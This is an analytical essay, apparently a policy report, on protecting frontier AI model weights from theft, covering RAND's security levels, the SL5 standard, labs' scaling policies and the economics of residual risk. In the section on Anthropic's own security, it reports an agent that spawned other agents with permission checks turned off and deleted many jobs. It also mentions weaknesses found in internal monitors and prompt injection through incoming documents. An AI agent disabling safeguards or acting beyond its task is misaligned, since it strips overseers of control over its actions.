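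Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied on July 27 in *Our position on open-weights models*. He denied that Anthropic had ever advocated a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good. He wrote that banning American businesses from using them would protect companies like his from competition but do little for safety, because legitimate American businesses are unlikely to include terrorists. He is more worried that an authoritarian government will build the most powerful models, which it could do without publishing anything. He therefore wants tighter controls on chips and action against large-scale distillation.

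To address misuse, Amodei proposes mandatory safety tests before release for all sufficiently capable models, open and closed. He agrees with the signatories about competition and customers' control, but he doubts that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly make a pandemic virus from widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. The signatories' claim about defenders is more plausible for hacking, because defenders can adapt faster there.

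Both sides have money at stake. Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) points out that closed-model companies stand to gain from closer scrutiny of open models, and David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, has warned of regulatory capture. Nvidia sells the chips people use to run open models, and Microsoft and Amazon rent out the machines. OpenAI and Google could sign without giving up much, since the letter doesn't oblige them to publish their best weights.

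The main disagreement is about what to do before anyone knows whether a model is dangerous. Microsoft and the other signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is reasonable for a service that its developer can correct, but if the first demonstrated harm is an epidemic, it will be too late to withdraw the weights. Amodei's tests would come early enough, and could also clear an open model that critics wrongly fear. As he acknowledges, they would work only if every country with capable developers took part, including China. He thinks limited cooperation against biological weapons is possible because it is in China's interest too.

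## Security levels under each reason for secrecy

A company that decides not to publish its weights must still choose how well to guard them. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* defines five security levels, each by the strongest attacker it should stop. It describes what each level requires, but not which level a company should choose. Treating the weights as property can lead to a different choice than treating them as a hazard, and the higher levels are expensive enough for the difference to matter.

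### How RAND built the scale

RAND interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen held senior posts at frontier AI companies, eight of them in information security. The others were six government security specialists, six prominent figures from the security industry, four independent AI experts who had worked at frontier companies, and two specialists in threats from insiders (people whose job or contract gives them access to the systems that hold the weights).

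RAND then listed 38 attack vectors, or methods that could bring a thief closer to the weights. A method qualified if RAND found a real case in which it had worked, if several experts vouched for cases that were still secret, or if most of the experts who commented thought it was new but likely to work. The methods include exploiting out-of-date software, using stolen passwords, bribing people, compromising suppliers and breaking in with weapons. Attackers have already used the great majority of them against real targets.

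Next, RAND sorted attackers into five categories by operational capacity and asked the experts how likely each category was to succeed with each method. RAND used the answers to help decide which protective measures belong at each security level.

### Five kinds of attacker

An operational capacity describes an operation by the people, time, money and prior access behind it. The figures are rough upper limits.

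| | People | Time | Budget | Starting position | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1: amateur attempts | One, with limited professional expertise | Several days | $1,000 | No infrastructure or access | Hobbyists, or better hackers who try targets at random |
| OC2: professional opportunistic efforts | One, broadly capable | Several weeks | $10,000 | Personal hacking infrastructure, no access | Lone professionals, or skilled groups on low-priority jobs |
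| OC3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Ten experienced professionals | Several months | $1 million | Major infrastructure, no access | Famous criminal groups, well-resourced terrorists, industrial spies |
| OC4: standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions | 100, from several professions | A year | $10 million | Vast infrastructure and state powers, such as intercepting communications | Many intelligence agencies |
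| OC5: top-priority operations by the most capable institutions | 1,000, with expertise years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | State powers, plus infrastructure and access developed over decades | A handful of operations by the strongest states |

OC3 also includes insiders, who have less money and skill than a criminal gang but may already have access to sensitive systems. RAND groups the two because stopping either takes a similar investment, although the measures needed only partly overlap.

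An intelligence agency can fall into different categories for different operations. RAND estimates that the top countries can run OC4 operations more than 100 times a year, but they save OC5 operations for a few targets. The level of attack a company faces therefore depends partly on how much a state wants its weights, and a more capable model is likely to attract stronger attackers.

### Which attacker can do what

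The experts scored each method from 1 to 5 for each kind of attacker. A 1 means that a single operation has up to a 20% chance of success, and each further point adds 20 percentage points, so a 5 means more than 80%. The imagined target is an average technology company with only basic security. Success means that the method gets the thief closer to the weights, even if the thief needs other methods to finish the job. Here are eight of the 38 methods:

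| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attacking software that the owner has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Tricking staff (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a single zero-day vulnerability | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Compromising a supplier's equipment or services | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
| Bribing staff or winning their cooperation | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
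| Getting an agent hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network that has no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Armed break-in | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |

In the full table, nine methods score 1 for every attacker up to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, though RAND counts eight in its text. Most involve people, buildings or hardware rather than ordinary hacking. A company that prepares only for criminals could therefore overlook them.

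The scores are a rough centre of opinion. The experts mostly agreed about ordinary hacking and about weaker attackers, but differed widely over what states can do. A low score is also less reassuring if an attacker can try repeatedly. If one attempt succeeds with probability p and n attempts are independent,

chance of at least one success = 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 30% chance of success, and the attempts are independent, at least one of five will succeed 83% of the time. Real attempts are rarely independent, because a company that catches one will probably fix the weakness behind it. But most attacks by states stay secret for years.

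The scores also date from 2024, and AI has since improved. RAND's *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* describes a study in which people with AI help struggled with hacking exercises and almost never solved the harder ones. RAND later gave the same exercises to Claude Code, an AI agent that writes and runs programs. With newer models, the agent solved each one in under an hour, for less than $20 in total. The exercises were probably easier than breaking into a well-defended company, but $20 is 2% of an OC1 attacker's budget. RAND defines attackers by their resources, and the same resources now buy more skill, so measures that stopped an OC1 or OC2 attacker in 2024 may no longer be enough.

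### What each level adds

Each level includes everything from the levels below it.

| Level | What the system should stop | Examples of added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Likely stops amateur attempts (OC1) | Standard security products, two-step logins, access logs, some encryption of weights |
| SL2 | Likely stops most professional opportunistic efforts (OC2) | Weights only on servers and never on laptops, a record of every copy, outside security reviews |
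| SL3 | Likely stops cybercrime syndicates or insiders (OC3) | Fewer people with access, software that makes copying difficult, approval by more than one person |
| SL4 | Likely stops most standard operations by leading cyber-capable institutions (OC4) | Isolated storage, limits on outgoing data built into hardware, vetting of investors |
| SL5 | Could plausibly stop most top-priority operations by the most capable institutions (OC5) | A completely isolated network, supervision of everyone with access, protection equal to that for top-secret intelligence |

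RAND defines SL5, the highest security level, with less certainty than SL3. An SL3 system "likely" stops its attackers, while for SL5 it is enough that someone could plausibly claim the system stops its attackers.

RAND mostly assigned each measure to the level matching the weakest attacker who scored above 1 on the method the measure guards against. For example, OC3 attackers score 1 on getting an agent hired and OC4 attackers score 3, so measures aimed specifically at planted employees belong in SL4. RAND adjusted the results after further discussion with the experts. It offers the lists as benchmarks and accepts that a company may reach the same level in another way.

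A company can't make up for a gap in one area of security by spending more in another. Excellent network security doesn't help if an engineer has left a second copy of the weights on a poorly guarded server. RAND also asks for several independent layers of security, with two at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. An attacker with an even chance of beating each layer would get past two layers 25% of the time, four 6% of the time and eight 0.4% of the time. A stronger attacker with an 80% chance at each layer would still beat all eight 17% of the time. Fully independent layers are also hard to build, because one administrator or supplier may have access to several of them.

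From SL4 upwards, RAND does not rely on software alone to protect the most sensitive points. It recommends confidential computing, in which a chip decrypts the weights only in a protected area that even the machine's administrator cannot read. The experts overwhelmingly agreed that this was important, but it wasn't ready for production in mid-2024. Two years later, the leaders whom Gekker and colleagues consulted ranked it fourth among the most important security priorities. A tamper-proof hardware module for weights, which engineers have yet to develop, came eighth.

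The experts agreed much less about the top two levels than about SL1 and SL2. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. If the second group is right, SL5 can only mean the best security anyone can achieve.

### Why SL5 was out of reach

RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was "currently not possible". It did not believe that existing products and normal industry practice could protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. RAND's benchmark therefore isolates the weights completely except when they are in production use, and RAND acknowledged that companies needed more research before they could serve customers while meeting SL5.

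One missing part was a device that would run a model without releasing its weights, much as existing security hardware uses a secret key without revealing it. RAND also expected companies to need help from national security agencies. *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, by Nevo, the RAND study's lead author, proposes a national effort to reach that level.

In the talk *Security* (2025), Thiergart said it was an open question whether a company could keep running a model at SL5 at all. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry that wants to give American AI companies the option of SL5 within three years.

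### The SL5 Standard

*SL5 Standard for AI Security* (May 2026) sets out detailed requirements for an SL5 data centre. This first version covers only the parts that take longest, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. A company that wants the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029 has to start on them now.

The design places small, heavily guarded networks inside a larger one that has no connection to the outside world. Researchers write code and run many of their experiments on the larger network. The weights stay in the small networks, called "weight enclaves", along with the machines that train and run the models. Only tested and digitally signed code may run in an enclave, and nobody may program there interactively.

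Hardware also caps the data that can leave an enclave each day, like the ten-gigabyte limit in the earlier example. The cap works only if the weights are much larger than the answers that have to leave. Brown, Rivera and colleagues showed in *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (2026) that large file size protects weights less than planners once assumed. A company therefore has to set the limit with some margin and also keep monitoring the traffic.

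The buildings resemble the rooms where American agencies handle top-secret intelligence. They normally have no windows, and shielding blocks stray radio signals that could reveal what the machines are doing. Staff enter through double doors, leave their phones outside and never work alone. The standard sorts jobs into five levels of sensitivity. Everyone fills in a private version of the government's background form, and the people with the most access face new checks every 13 months and restrictions after they leave the company. But according to the standard, a private company can't vet people as thoroughly as a government can.

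Chips are another difficulty because they must encrypt the data they exchange, reject unapproved code and resist tampering. Manufacturers have to include these features before they finalise a chip's design, and suitable chips may not arrive in time. Hidden instructions in an incoming document could also make a model inside the network act against its owner. The standard requires companies to screen incoming data but describes reliable detection as an open research problem.

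The public cannot reach any part of the larger network, and the standard forbids external connections. An owner who followed the standard could use its model for research but apparently could not offer it as an ordinary internet service. For a company that makes its money by selling its model's answers, this may be a bigger obstacle than the cost of the building.

### How each view picks a level

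*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes the RAND approach as setting out what a company would need to do to stop a particular attacker, if the company wants to or others expect it to. The approach doesn't specify which attacker the company ought to stop. That depends on whether the weights are treated as property or as a hazard.

If model weights are treated as property, the owner asks who would profit from stealing them, how much it would lose as a result, and what it would cost to keep those thieves out. The owner moves up a security level only if the expected saving exceeds the cost. If protection against a foreign state costs more than the owner would lose, the owner can reasonably stop at SL3.

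On the hazard view, the owner asks who could use the weights to do grave harm they couldn't otherwise do, then chooses a security level that would stop the strongest of them. The owner also has to consider thieves who would sell or publish the weights, since the eventual attacker may be someone else. This level is a minimum, so an owner who can't afford it has to reduce the danger in another way, for example by deleting the weights or giving them to someone who can guard them.

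This reasoning does not always lead to SL5, even though a powerful state could do harm with almost any dangerous model. As with publication, the decision depends on how much harm the weights add. A state with thousands of skilled hackers gains less from a hacking model than a criminal gang does, and has more to fear from retaliation. If the state could cheaply build an equally good model, stopping the theft would achieve little. SL5 makes sense only when the weights would add a lot to even the strongest states' abilities, or when a state's copy might reach someone more reckless.

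### Four cases

The four models below are invented, and the levels are illustrative. RAND does not assign levels to particular models.

| Model | Property view | Hazard view |
|---|---|---|
| Profitable but harmless: an airline scheduling model | SL3 | No minimum |
| Commercially worthless but dangerous: a small biology model | SL1 | SL4 |
| Valuable and dangerous: a current frontier model | SL3 | SL5, or SL4 with restricted use until SL5 is possible |
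| A frontier model retired after five months | SL2 | SL4 until open-weight models match it, then no minimum |

Suppose the airline model earns $200 million a year by assigning crews to planes. The most likely thieves are competitors and employees who might join them, so the owner has good reason to choose SL3. If the restrictions on staff prove too annoying, the owner can drop to SL2 and accept more risk, since a rival airline scheduling its crews with the stolen model would not endanger passengers.

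The biology model belongs to a university group, which trained it on its own unpublished experiments and found that it could help make viruses more dangerous. Nobody would pay for it, so on the property view the department's ordinary computer security is enough. On the hazard view, the thieves to worry about are well-resourced terrorists (OC3) and states that might use an OC4 operation to help a weapons programme, which points to SL4. SL5 would add little, because a state willing to spend up to $1 billion on theft could probably do the experiments itself.

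A university can hardly run an SL4 data centre, and the model is too small for limits on outgoing data to protect it. Its seven billion weights, at two bytes each, take up only 14 gigabytes, which could leave in a day and a half under a limit of ten gigabytes a day. But the model has no customers, so it doesn't need a network connection. The group could move it to a single offline machine in a guarded government laboratory, or delete it. It may therefore be one of the cheapest models to protect, even though it is the most dangerous per dollar of revenue.

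The frontier model is the hardest case. Its owner would suffer most if a competitor sold the same service or a gang posted the weights online, and SL3 protects against many of the thieves who would do that. A foreign intelligence service might gain more from the weights than anyone else, but if it used them quietly, the owner would keep its customers. The owner would then be paying for SL4, and slowing its researchers down, to prevent a loss it might barely notice.

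On the hazard view, this quiet theft could be the worst one. The state could use the model to attack foreign power grids or speed up its own AI research, or lose its copy to another thief. Strong states would probably make stealing such a model a top priority, which suggests the owner needs SL5. Until SL5 is possible, the owner has to settle for SL4 and make up for the gap by restricting what it does with the weights. It could keep versions without refusal training off any system that serves customers, and delay training a more dangerous successor until its security has caught up.

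The last company withdraws its frontier model after five months because the successor is better and cheaper to run. Sales end, so under the property view, SL2 is enough to protect any design details the model shares with its successor. But retirement does not make the model less dangerous. If open-weight models take eight months from its release to match all its dangerous skills, then under the hazard view, the model stays at SL4 for three more months. SL4 is easier to maintain after retirement because the company can encrypt the weights, store them offline and divide the key among several people.

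If security depended on commercial value, the rules would not cover the biology model and would relax protection of the retired one too early. Requiring SL4 for every expensive model would burden the airline company without benefiting the public.

### What high security costs

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues extended RAND's scale from weights to the research ideas behind a model. They found that the measures at levels 1 and 2 are mostly good practice and barely get in the way. Staff start to notice the constraints at level 3, and levels 4 and 5 are likely to change how the whole organisation works. Ideas need broader restrictions than weights because they spread through conversations, documents and code. A company could therefore protect its weights at level 4 and its ideas at level 2, which would spare researchers many of the restrictions.

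Even for weights alone, the experts RAND interviewed disagreed strongly about how many people should have access. Some thought weights couldn't be secure unless the number fell to the low tens, while others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. RAND points out that interfaces that prevent copying would ease the conflict.

Security also slows research. If a security review adds half a day to a one-day experiment, a researcher who used to complete 20 experiments a month will complete about 13. If only three in ten experiments need direct access to the weights, and only those are reviewed, the researcher will complete about 17. The *SL5 Standard* reduces the loss this way by letting researchers test new code outside the enclaves. But interpretability research, which studies how a model works internally, needs direct access, so strict security may slow some of the work that makes models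 safer.

Staffing is a further problem. Thiergart argues that government security clearances take too long for the AI industry, and that dividing information among small groups, as secret government programmes do, would make research far too slow. AI companies also employ many foreign engineers who would be hard to replace, and few of their engineers want to move to a remote data centre. A company that copied an intelligence agency's rules might lose some of the people who know how to protect its models.

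Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts rarely disputed that strong security was expensive or that sophisticated attackers called for it. They disagreed about whether the protection was worth the expense in a given case. On the property view, the owner can settle that question alone. On the hazard view, the public also has a stake, because the delays security causes can hold back medical research and tools for defenders. A careful company might also fall behind a careless one, which would then hold the most capable weights. Requiring the same level of security from every company with equally dangerous weights would reduce that risk without lowering the level.

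## What developers promise and how well weights are guarded

RAND leaves companies to choose their own security level, and Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have each published a framework for doing so. All three base the protection of weights on what a model can do, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon needs more security than one that couldn't, regardless of how much money each makes. In this respect the companies treat weights as a hazard, but they have been careful about how much they promise.

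### Which capabilities call for stronger security

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect on July 8. For each dangerous capability, it sets out what Anthropic plans to do regardless of what its rivals do, and what Anthropic thinks every frontier developer should do. The plans mostly rely on ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), a set of safeguards and security controls that Anthropic has used for its stronger models since May 2025. In February 2026, Claude Sonnet 4 was the most capable model still under the weaker ASL-2, according to Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026). ASL-3 and RAND's SL3 are different standards, despite their similar names.

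The table compares Anthropic's policy with Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* and OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, both as published in 2025.

| Developer | Capability | What the developer plans or promises | What it recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Significantly helping people with basic training to make known chemical or biological weapons | ASL-3 or better | Precautions against opportunistic theft |
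| Anthropic | Replacing the world-leading specialists needed for a new weapon | ASL-3 or better, for a wider range of uses | Roughly SL4 |
| Anthropic | Automating or dramatically speeding up AI research | Research on security against the best-resourced attackers | Roughly SL4 |
| Google DeepMind | Substantially helping with weapons of mass destruction or severe cyberattacks | No fixed promise | SL2 |
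| Google DeepMind | Substantially speeding up AI research | No fixed promise | SL3 |
| Google DeepMind | Fully automating AI research | No fixed promise | SL4 |
| OpenAI | "High" capability in biology and chemistry, hacking or AI self-improvement | OpenAI's own "High" security standard | No RAND level |
| OpenAI | "Critical" capability in the same areas | No further development until OpenAI has specified stronger protection | No RAND level |

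OpenAI's promise is the firmest of the three but also the hardest to check. OpenAI defines its "High" standard by types of control, such as access management and monitoring, rather than by the attacker those controls should stop, so an outsider can't tell whether the standard amounts to SL2, SL3 or something else. OpenAI also reserves the right to relax its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards, as long as it publicly acknowledges the change and judges that it would not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

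In 2025 Anthropic treated hacking as a capability to keep under review. rud.is points out that the company's current policy has no threshold for it, even though hacking accounted for more of the changes in Anthropic's August risk report than anything else. Mythos 5 gets ASL-3 protection because of what it might do in biology. If Anthropic trained a model with the same hacking skills but no knowledge of biological viruses, no threshold would clearly require the same security.

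### Why Google DeepMind asks for less in biology

Google DeepMind sets a lower security level for a model that could help cause mass deaths (SL2) than for one that automates computer research (SL4), because the levels depend on who could steal the weights and use them. It accepts that a leak of the first model could be highly damaging, but argues that the people it would help most have few resources and are unlikely to manage the theft.

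If a model can automate AI research, the worry is that a thief with enough computing power could use it to build much stronger models quickly, perhaps before anyone had a defence against them. Those with that much computing power are mostly states and large companies, and states also have skilled hackers. Google DeepMind therefore recommends very strong security for such a model, while accepting that it may be costly.

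The second argument is better than the first, which overlooks thieves who would sell or publish the weights. SL2 would be enough only if every thief who could get past it was sure to keep the weights private.

Google DeepMind recommends its levels to the whole field and says its own adoption of them may depend on what other developers do. Anthropic took a similar step in 2026.

### How the thresholds move

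A company can change the security its model needs by changing either the model or the threshold. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), which took effect in February, the higher threshold for biological and chemical weapons required potential damage "far beyond" that of COVID-19. Since May 26, damage comparable to COVID-19 has been enough. But the capability requirement has probably become harder to meet, because the model must now be able to stand in for one of a small number of top specialists, perhaps a few hundred in the world, whereas before it only had to give significant help to a moderately resourced team.

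Two weeks after that change, Anthropic released Mythos 5, which it judged to be just short of the threshold. Anthropic says the revision better matches the threat it has in mind, which may well be right. But Anthropic also writes the threshold, judges the test results and pays for the security, so it has an obvious interest in where the threshold is set.

The threshold for automated AI research has also changed. A model now meets it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automation, so that two years of progress happen in one. If computing power and efficiency each normally triple in a year, for example, the combined gain in a year would rise from 9-fold to 81-fold.

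In July, Anthropic added that the second test is not met when AI merely prevents progress from slowing, reasoning that such a trend would probably continue rather than accelerate. The risk from theft, however, depends on how much the model would help the thief. Suppose research at Anthropic would run at half its present speed without the model. Progress there looks steady, but a foreign laboratory that stole the model might double its own pace. The weights could therefore be extremely valuable to a hostile state before Anthropic's measure of progress shows anything unusual.

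### Which insiders ASL-3 covers

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) lists activists, criminal gangs, terrorists, corporate spies and state hackers who attack many targets with well-known techniques among the attackers that ASL-3 security should stop. The list excludes states that specifically target Anthropic, as well as about ten other groups that have state-level resources and can build new attacks from zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic reasoned that a model at this level would not meaningfully add to the harm such attackers can already do. The hazard view would also choose a security level by how much harm a theft would add, but Anthropic's reasoning overlooks that a state might lose its copy to someone less capable.

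Version 2.2 also widened the standard's exclusion of insiders, which had covered only highly sophisticated insiders under the influence of a state. From May 14, 2025, the standard excluded all insiders whom a state had compromised and all "sophisticated" insiders. Eight days later, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4, its first model under ASL-3.

Anthropic defines a "sophisticated" insider by access rather than skill, which makes the term confusing. A sophisticated insider has continuing access to systems that process the weights, or can request temporary access. A basic insider has no such access and cannot request it. Anthropic therefore intends ASL-3 to stop a salesperson who tries to get at the weights, but does not claim that it would stop an engineer who works on those systems every day. The standard might also not cover some employees of the cloud companies that run Anthropic's models,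 though version 2.2 required Anthropic to document how it would meet ASL-3 on a partner's machines.

Anthropic gives three reasons for the change. The biological danger it had in mind required many people to have an unguarded model, and a universal jailbreak seemed more likely than theft to cause that. It also thought that so few employees could steal the weights that they added little to the risk. In AI research, its main concern was that a model might sabotage the company from within, which doesn't require theft.

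The first reason is weak because one disgruntled engineer could post the weights online and give everyone a model without safeguards, which is harder to undo than a jailbreak. A small group of employees can still pose a real risk. If 300 people have access and each has a one in 10,000 chance of stealing the weights in a given year, the chance of at least one theft that year is about 3%. Anthropic could reasonably accept this risk for the models of May 2025, but it would need to decide again for a model that is nearly good enough to replace a leading weapons scientist.

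Because of the exclusion, a company could meet ASL-3 in full and still fall short of SL3. RAND expects an SL3 system to stop insiders as well as criminal gangs.

### From a promise to a recommendation

Under version 2.2, if Anthropic had a model that required ASL-3 security the company couldn't provide, it would look for a quicker measure that gave the same assurance, such as keeping the weights on an isolated network. If that failed, it would delete the weights. It would also stop training any model of equal or greater capability until its security was adequate. Anthropic expected ASL-3 security to occupy roughly 5–10% of its employees.

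The policy also mentioned a stricter standard, ASL-4, which would protect weights from states. Anthropic had not yet written that standard, but said a model that could dramatically speed up AI progress would need at least that much security.

Version 3.0 replaced this arrangement on February 24, 2026. It recommends that the industry adopt protection roughly in line with SL4, but Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" this recommendation on its own. If a model can replace top weapons specialists, Anthropic plans to keep protections at least as strong as ASL-3 and extend them to more kinds of use. Crossing that threshold would therefore not oblige Anthropic to guard the weights any better than it does now. It would have to discuss in its next risk report whether it had crossed the threshold and whether it met the recommended standard. Anthropic publishes these reports every three to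 six months.

For automated AI research, Anthropic promises to carry out "moonshot" projects on security against the world's best-resourced attackers. It also promises to collect logs of all critical AI development work and use AI to search them for threats from people and models. Both would be useful, but a company can complete a research project and still be unable to keep a foreign intelligence service out. Anthropic sets more specific goals in a separate published roadmap, but describes them as public goals rather than hard commitments.

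Anthropic justified the change as a response to a collective action problem. It argued that the danger to the public depends on what every developer does, and that if a careful company stops work while careless ones continue, the careless ones will set the pace of development. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

A simple calculation gives this argument some support, because it shows that one careful company can't make the public safe when others hold equally dangerous models. Suppose three companies have such models, and each has a 20% chance of losing its weights in a given year. The chance that thieves get at least one set is 49%. If one company cuts its own risk to 2%, that chance falls only to 37%, and thieves may concentrate on the other two. If all three companies make the same improvement, it falls to 6%.

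But the argument justifies continuing to train models better than it justifies weak security. A company that pauses may lose its lead to a careless rival, but poor security may also help that rival catch up, by letting it steal the company's best model instead of developing its own. When a company is clearly ahead, nobody else has an equivalent file to steal, so whether a thief can get a model that capable depends mostly on that company's security.

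Anthropic accepts firmer duties in two situations, both involving models that meet its threshold for automated AI research, which it calls highly capable. If it clearly leads, it will require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is under control, and will delay development and release until it has one or loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model has good safety measures, it will match them, also delaying its work if necessary. Neither duty applies when several companies are close together and at least one is careless, which is when thieves have the most targets. Anthropic's policy leaves the decision in that case to the company's own judgement, though the company says it would strongly consider a pause in other cases too.

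### Why a regulated rival is not a threat

For automated AI research, Anthropic recommends that a developer choose its security level by considering the strongest plausible attackers, except those bound by a credible safety regime covering the whole industry. Companies inside the regime would not have to treat one another as "threats to each other's model weights". This unusual exception appears in version 3.4 and, word for word, in the earlier version 3.0. Anthropic's recommendation on new biological and chemical weapons includes a similar exception.

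If inspectors made both Anthropic and OpenAI guard dangerous weights at SL4, run them with effective safeguards and control how their own staff use them, OpenAI would have to follow the same rules for Claude's weights if it stole them. The public would have one more copy to worry about, but terrorists would be no closer to using it. On the hazard view, guarding against this theft adds little to public safety, and the money would be better spent on keeping out attackers whom nobody supervises.

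The exception makes almost no sense on the property view. Theft by OpenAI would be among the most damaging Anthropic could suffer, because OpenAI has the chips to run Claude, the engineers to learn from it and hundreds of millions of customers to sell it to. Safety inspections would not restore Anthropic's lost sales. The exception is based on how little catastrophic harm would follow if a rival stole the weights, not on any hope that inspectors would discourage the theft.

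Anthropic would presumably keep protecting Claude from OpenAI for commercial reasons, and the theft would still be illegal. The exception applies only to the minimum level of protection that safety requires, and it has no practical effect yet because no regime of this kind exists. A workable regime would need to last, since a company that left it, or whose government withdrew, would still have the stolen weights. The regime would also have to cover the states most capable of theft before it could lower the required level of protection by much.

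### What Anthropic admits about its own security

Anthropic's second risk report, published on August 14, 2026, includes an appendix on the security of its weights. According to rud.is, Anthropic's ASL-3 security standard aims to stop criminal groups, activists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or state attackers who chain together new zero-day vulnerabilities. Anthropic states that no frontier developer, including itself, currently meets the higher standard of stopping those attackers. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*, adds that the company is investing heavily to meet it.

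In 2025, Anthropic could say that it left states out because they would gain little from the model. That explanation is harder to defend for Mythos 5, which the company places just below the higher weapons threshold. Anthropic now seems to exclude states more because nobody yet has stronger protection than because it considers that protection unnecessary.

The appendix lists ten controls. Anthropic limits how much data can leave its network and requires two people to approve access to weights. Only approved programs may run. Staff need physical security keys and authorised devices, and those with high cloud privileges must log in again every hour. Other controls restrict where in the cloud files can be stored, divide the network into zones, block sensitive commands from unapproved locations and monitor the whole system for unusual activity.

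This is a serious list. RAND's SL3 includes approval by more than one person, and its SL4 includes limits on outgoing data that are built into hardware. But Anthropic removed its caveats on six of the ten controls from the public version without identifying which six, so readers can't tell how completely any one control works.

rud.is also reports two trends that Anthropic expects to make theft harder to prevent. The company keeps adding computing power from different providers, some with better security than others, and each new site gives attackers another place to try. Meanwhile, models improve faster than defences do, so the thieves worth worrying about become more capable too.

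AI agents are a further problem because they can act as insiders. In one incident, an Anthropic employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a group of machines with very sensitive resources. Old instructions caused it to start other agents with their permission checks turned off. Neither the employee's use of AI nor the extra agents were monitored, and one of the agents deleted a large number of other jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but has no record to confirm this.

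Staff discovered the problem because the jobs had disappeared. rud.is does not say that any weights were at risk, but an agent that had quietly copied a file would have left no such sign. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have blocked the agents from skipping permission checks. Its monitoring still doesn't cover all employees and all use of sensitive machines, and the monitors examine only 0.2% of requests for some internal traffic. During three weeks of work in February and March, an outside tester from METR found several new weaknesses in the monitors, some of which Anthropic has patched.

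### The reported SL3 ratings

The *Financial Times*, citing two people familiar with the matter, reported on December 4, 2026, that Anthropic and OpenAI were at or just below SL3. Reuters could not verify the report, according to its account in the Jerusalem Post's *China-tied hackers use AI tool in CIA, FBI breaches*. The summary of Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, places both companies below SL3, a stronger claim than the one Reuters describes.

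Brianna Rosen, a former National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security, told the newspaper that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3". According to Mehta, she said better protection would mean isolating systems from outside networks, tightening control of suppliers and restricting what employees can access. All of these could slow the development of new models. Rosen also wants the government to give AI companies classified assessments of the threats they face. Anne Neuberger, a former deputy national security adviser, said the companies could do much more and should be required to.

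According to Faisal, Anthropic objected that RAND had carried out the assessments without access to Anthropic's internal systems. This is a fair objection to any precise rating. An outside reviewer can study published policies, interview people and examine past incidents, but can't check whether an approval rule has exceptions or whether an old server holds a forgotten copy of the weights. The reviewer might equally miss either a strong defence that Anthropic keeps secret or a serious weakness, such as agents running with their permission checks turned off, so the objection gives no reason to assume that the true level is higher than RAND's rating.

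Other public evidence does not settle the exact level either. The newsletter post *Closing the AI Security Gap* had earlier rated frontier companies' security as broadly equivalent to SL3, but that rating may have been based on much the same information. CBS News' *3 guys hacked OpenAI using a rival Anthropic model* (2026) reports that researchers from Hacktron, a small Indian firm, broke into OpenAI. The breach is embarrassing for a company that ought to keep out professional criminals, but the report does not show that the researchers reached the machines that hold its weights, which can be much harder to enter than its ordinary systems.

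The evidence is much stronger on the more important question of whether these companies can stop a capable state. Anthropic itself says it can't reliably stop the most advanced state attacks, and a company has little to gain by inventing that weakness. The reported SL3 rating is consistent with this, because SL3 isn't designed to stop states. For OpenAI, the evidence depends more on the newspaper's sources and on Rosen. Anthropic also says no frontier developer does better, which is plausible because RAND thought SL5 impossible in 2024, but Anthropic can't inspect its rivals' systems. The reported ratings don't cover Google DeepMind, which could be better or worse protected than Anthropic or OpenAI.

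## How much risk of theft is acceptable

No security system reduces the chance of theft to zero, so a company that keeps dangerous weights always accepts some remaining risk of theft and resulting harm, called residual risk. RAND's security levels specify which attackers a system should stop, but not what probability of failure is tolerable. An economist would ask when more security stops being worth its cost, which depends on whose losses count and on how many other companies hold equally dangerous weights.

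### The Gordon-Loeb model

*The Economics of Information Security Investment* (Gordon and Loeb, 2002) presents the best-known economic model of security spending. Under this model, a company should keep spending on security until another dollar would reduce its expected loss by less than a dollar.

Let v be the chance of a theft in a year if the company adds nothing to its existing security. Let z be its extra spending that year, and let a measure how effective the spending is. In the simplest version,

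chance of theft = v / (az + 1)

Each further dollar helps less than the one before. If v is 20% and a is 0.02 per million dollars, the first $50 million cuts the chance of theft to 10%, but the next $50 million cuts it only to 6.7%. If a theft would cost the company L, its total expected cost for the year is

cost = z + L × v / (az + 1)

This cost is lowest where its slope is zero, which happens when (az + 1)² = avL. Solving for z gives the best amount to spend:

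z* = (√(avL) − 1) / a

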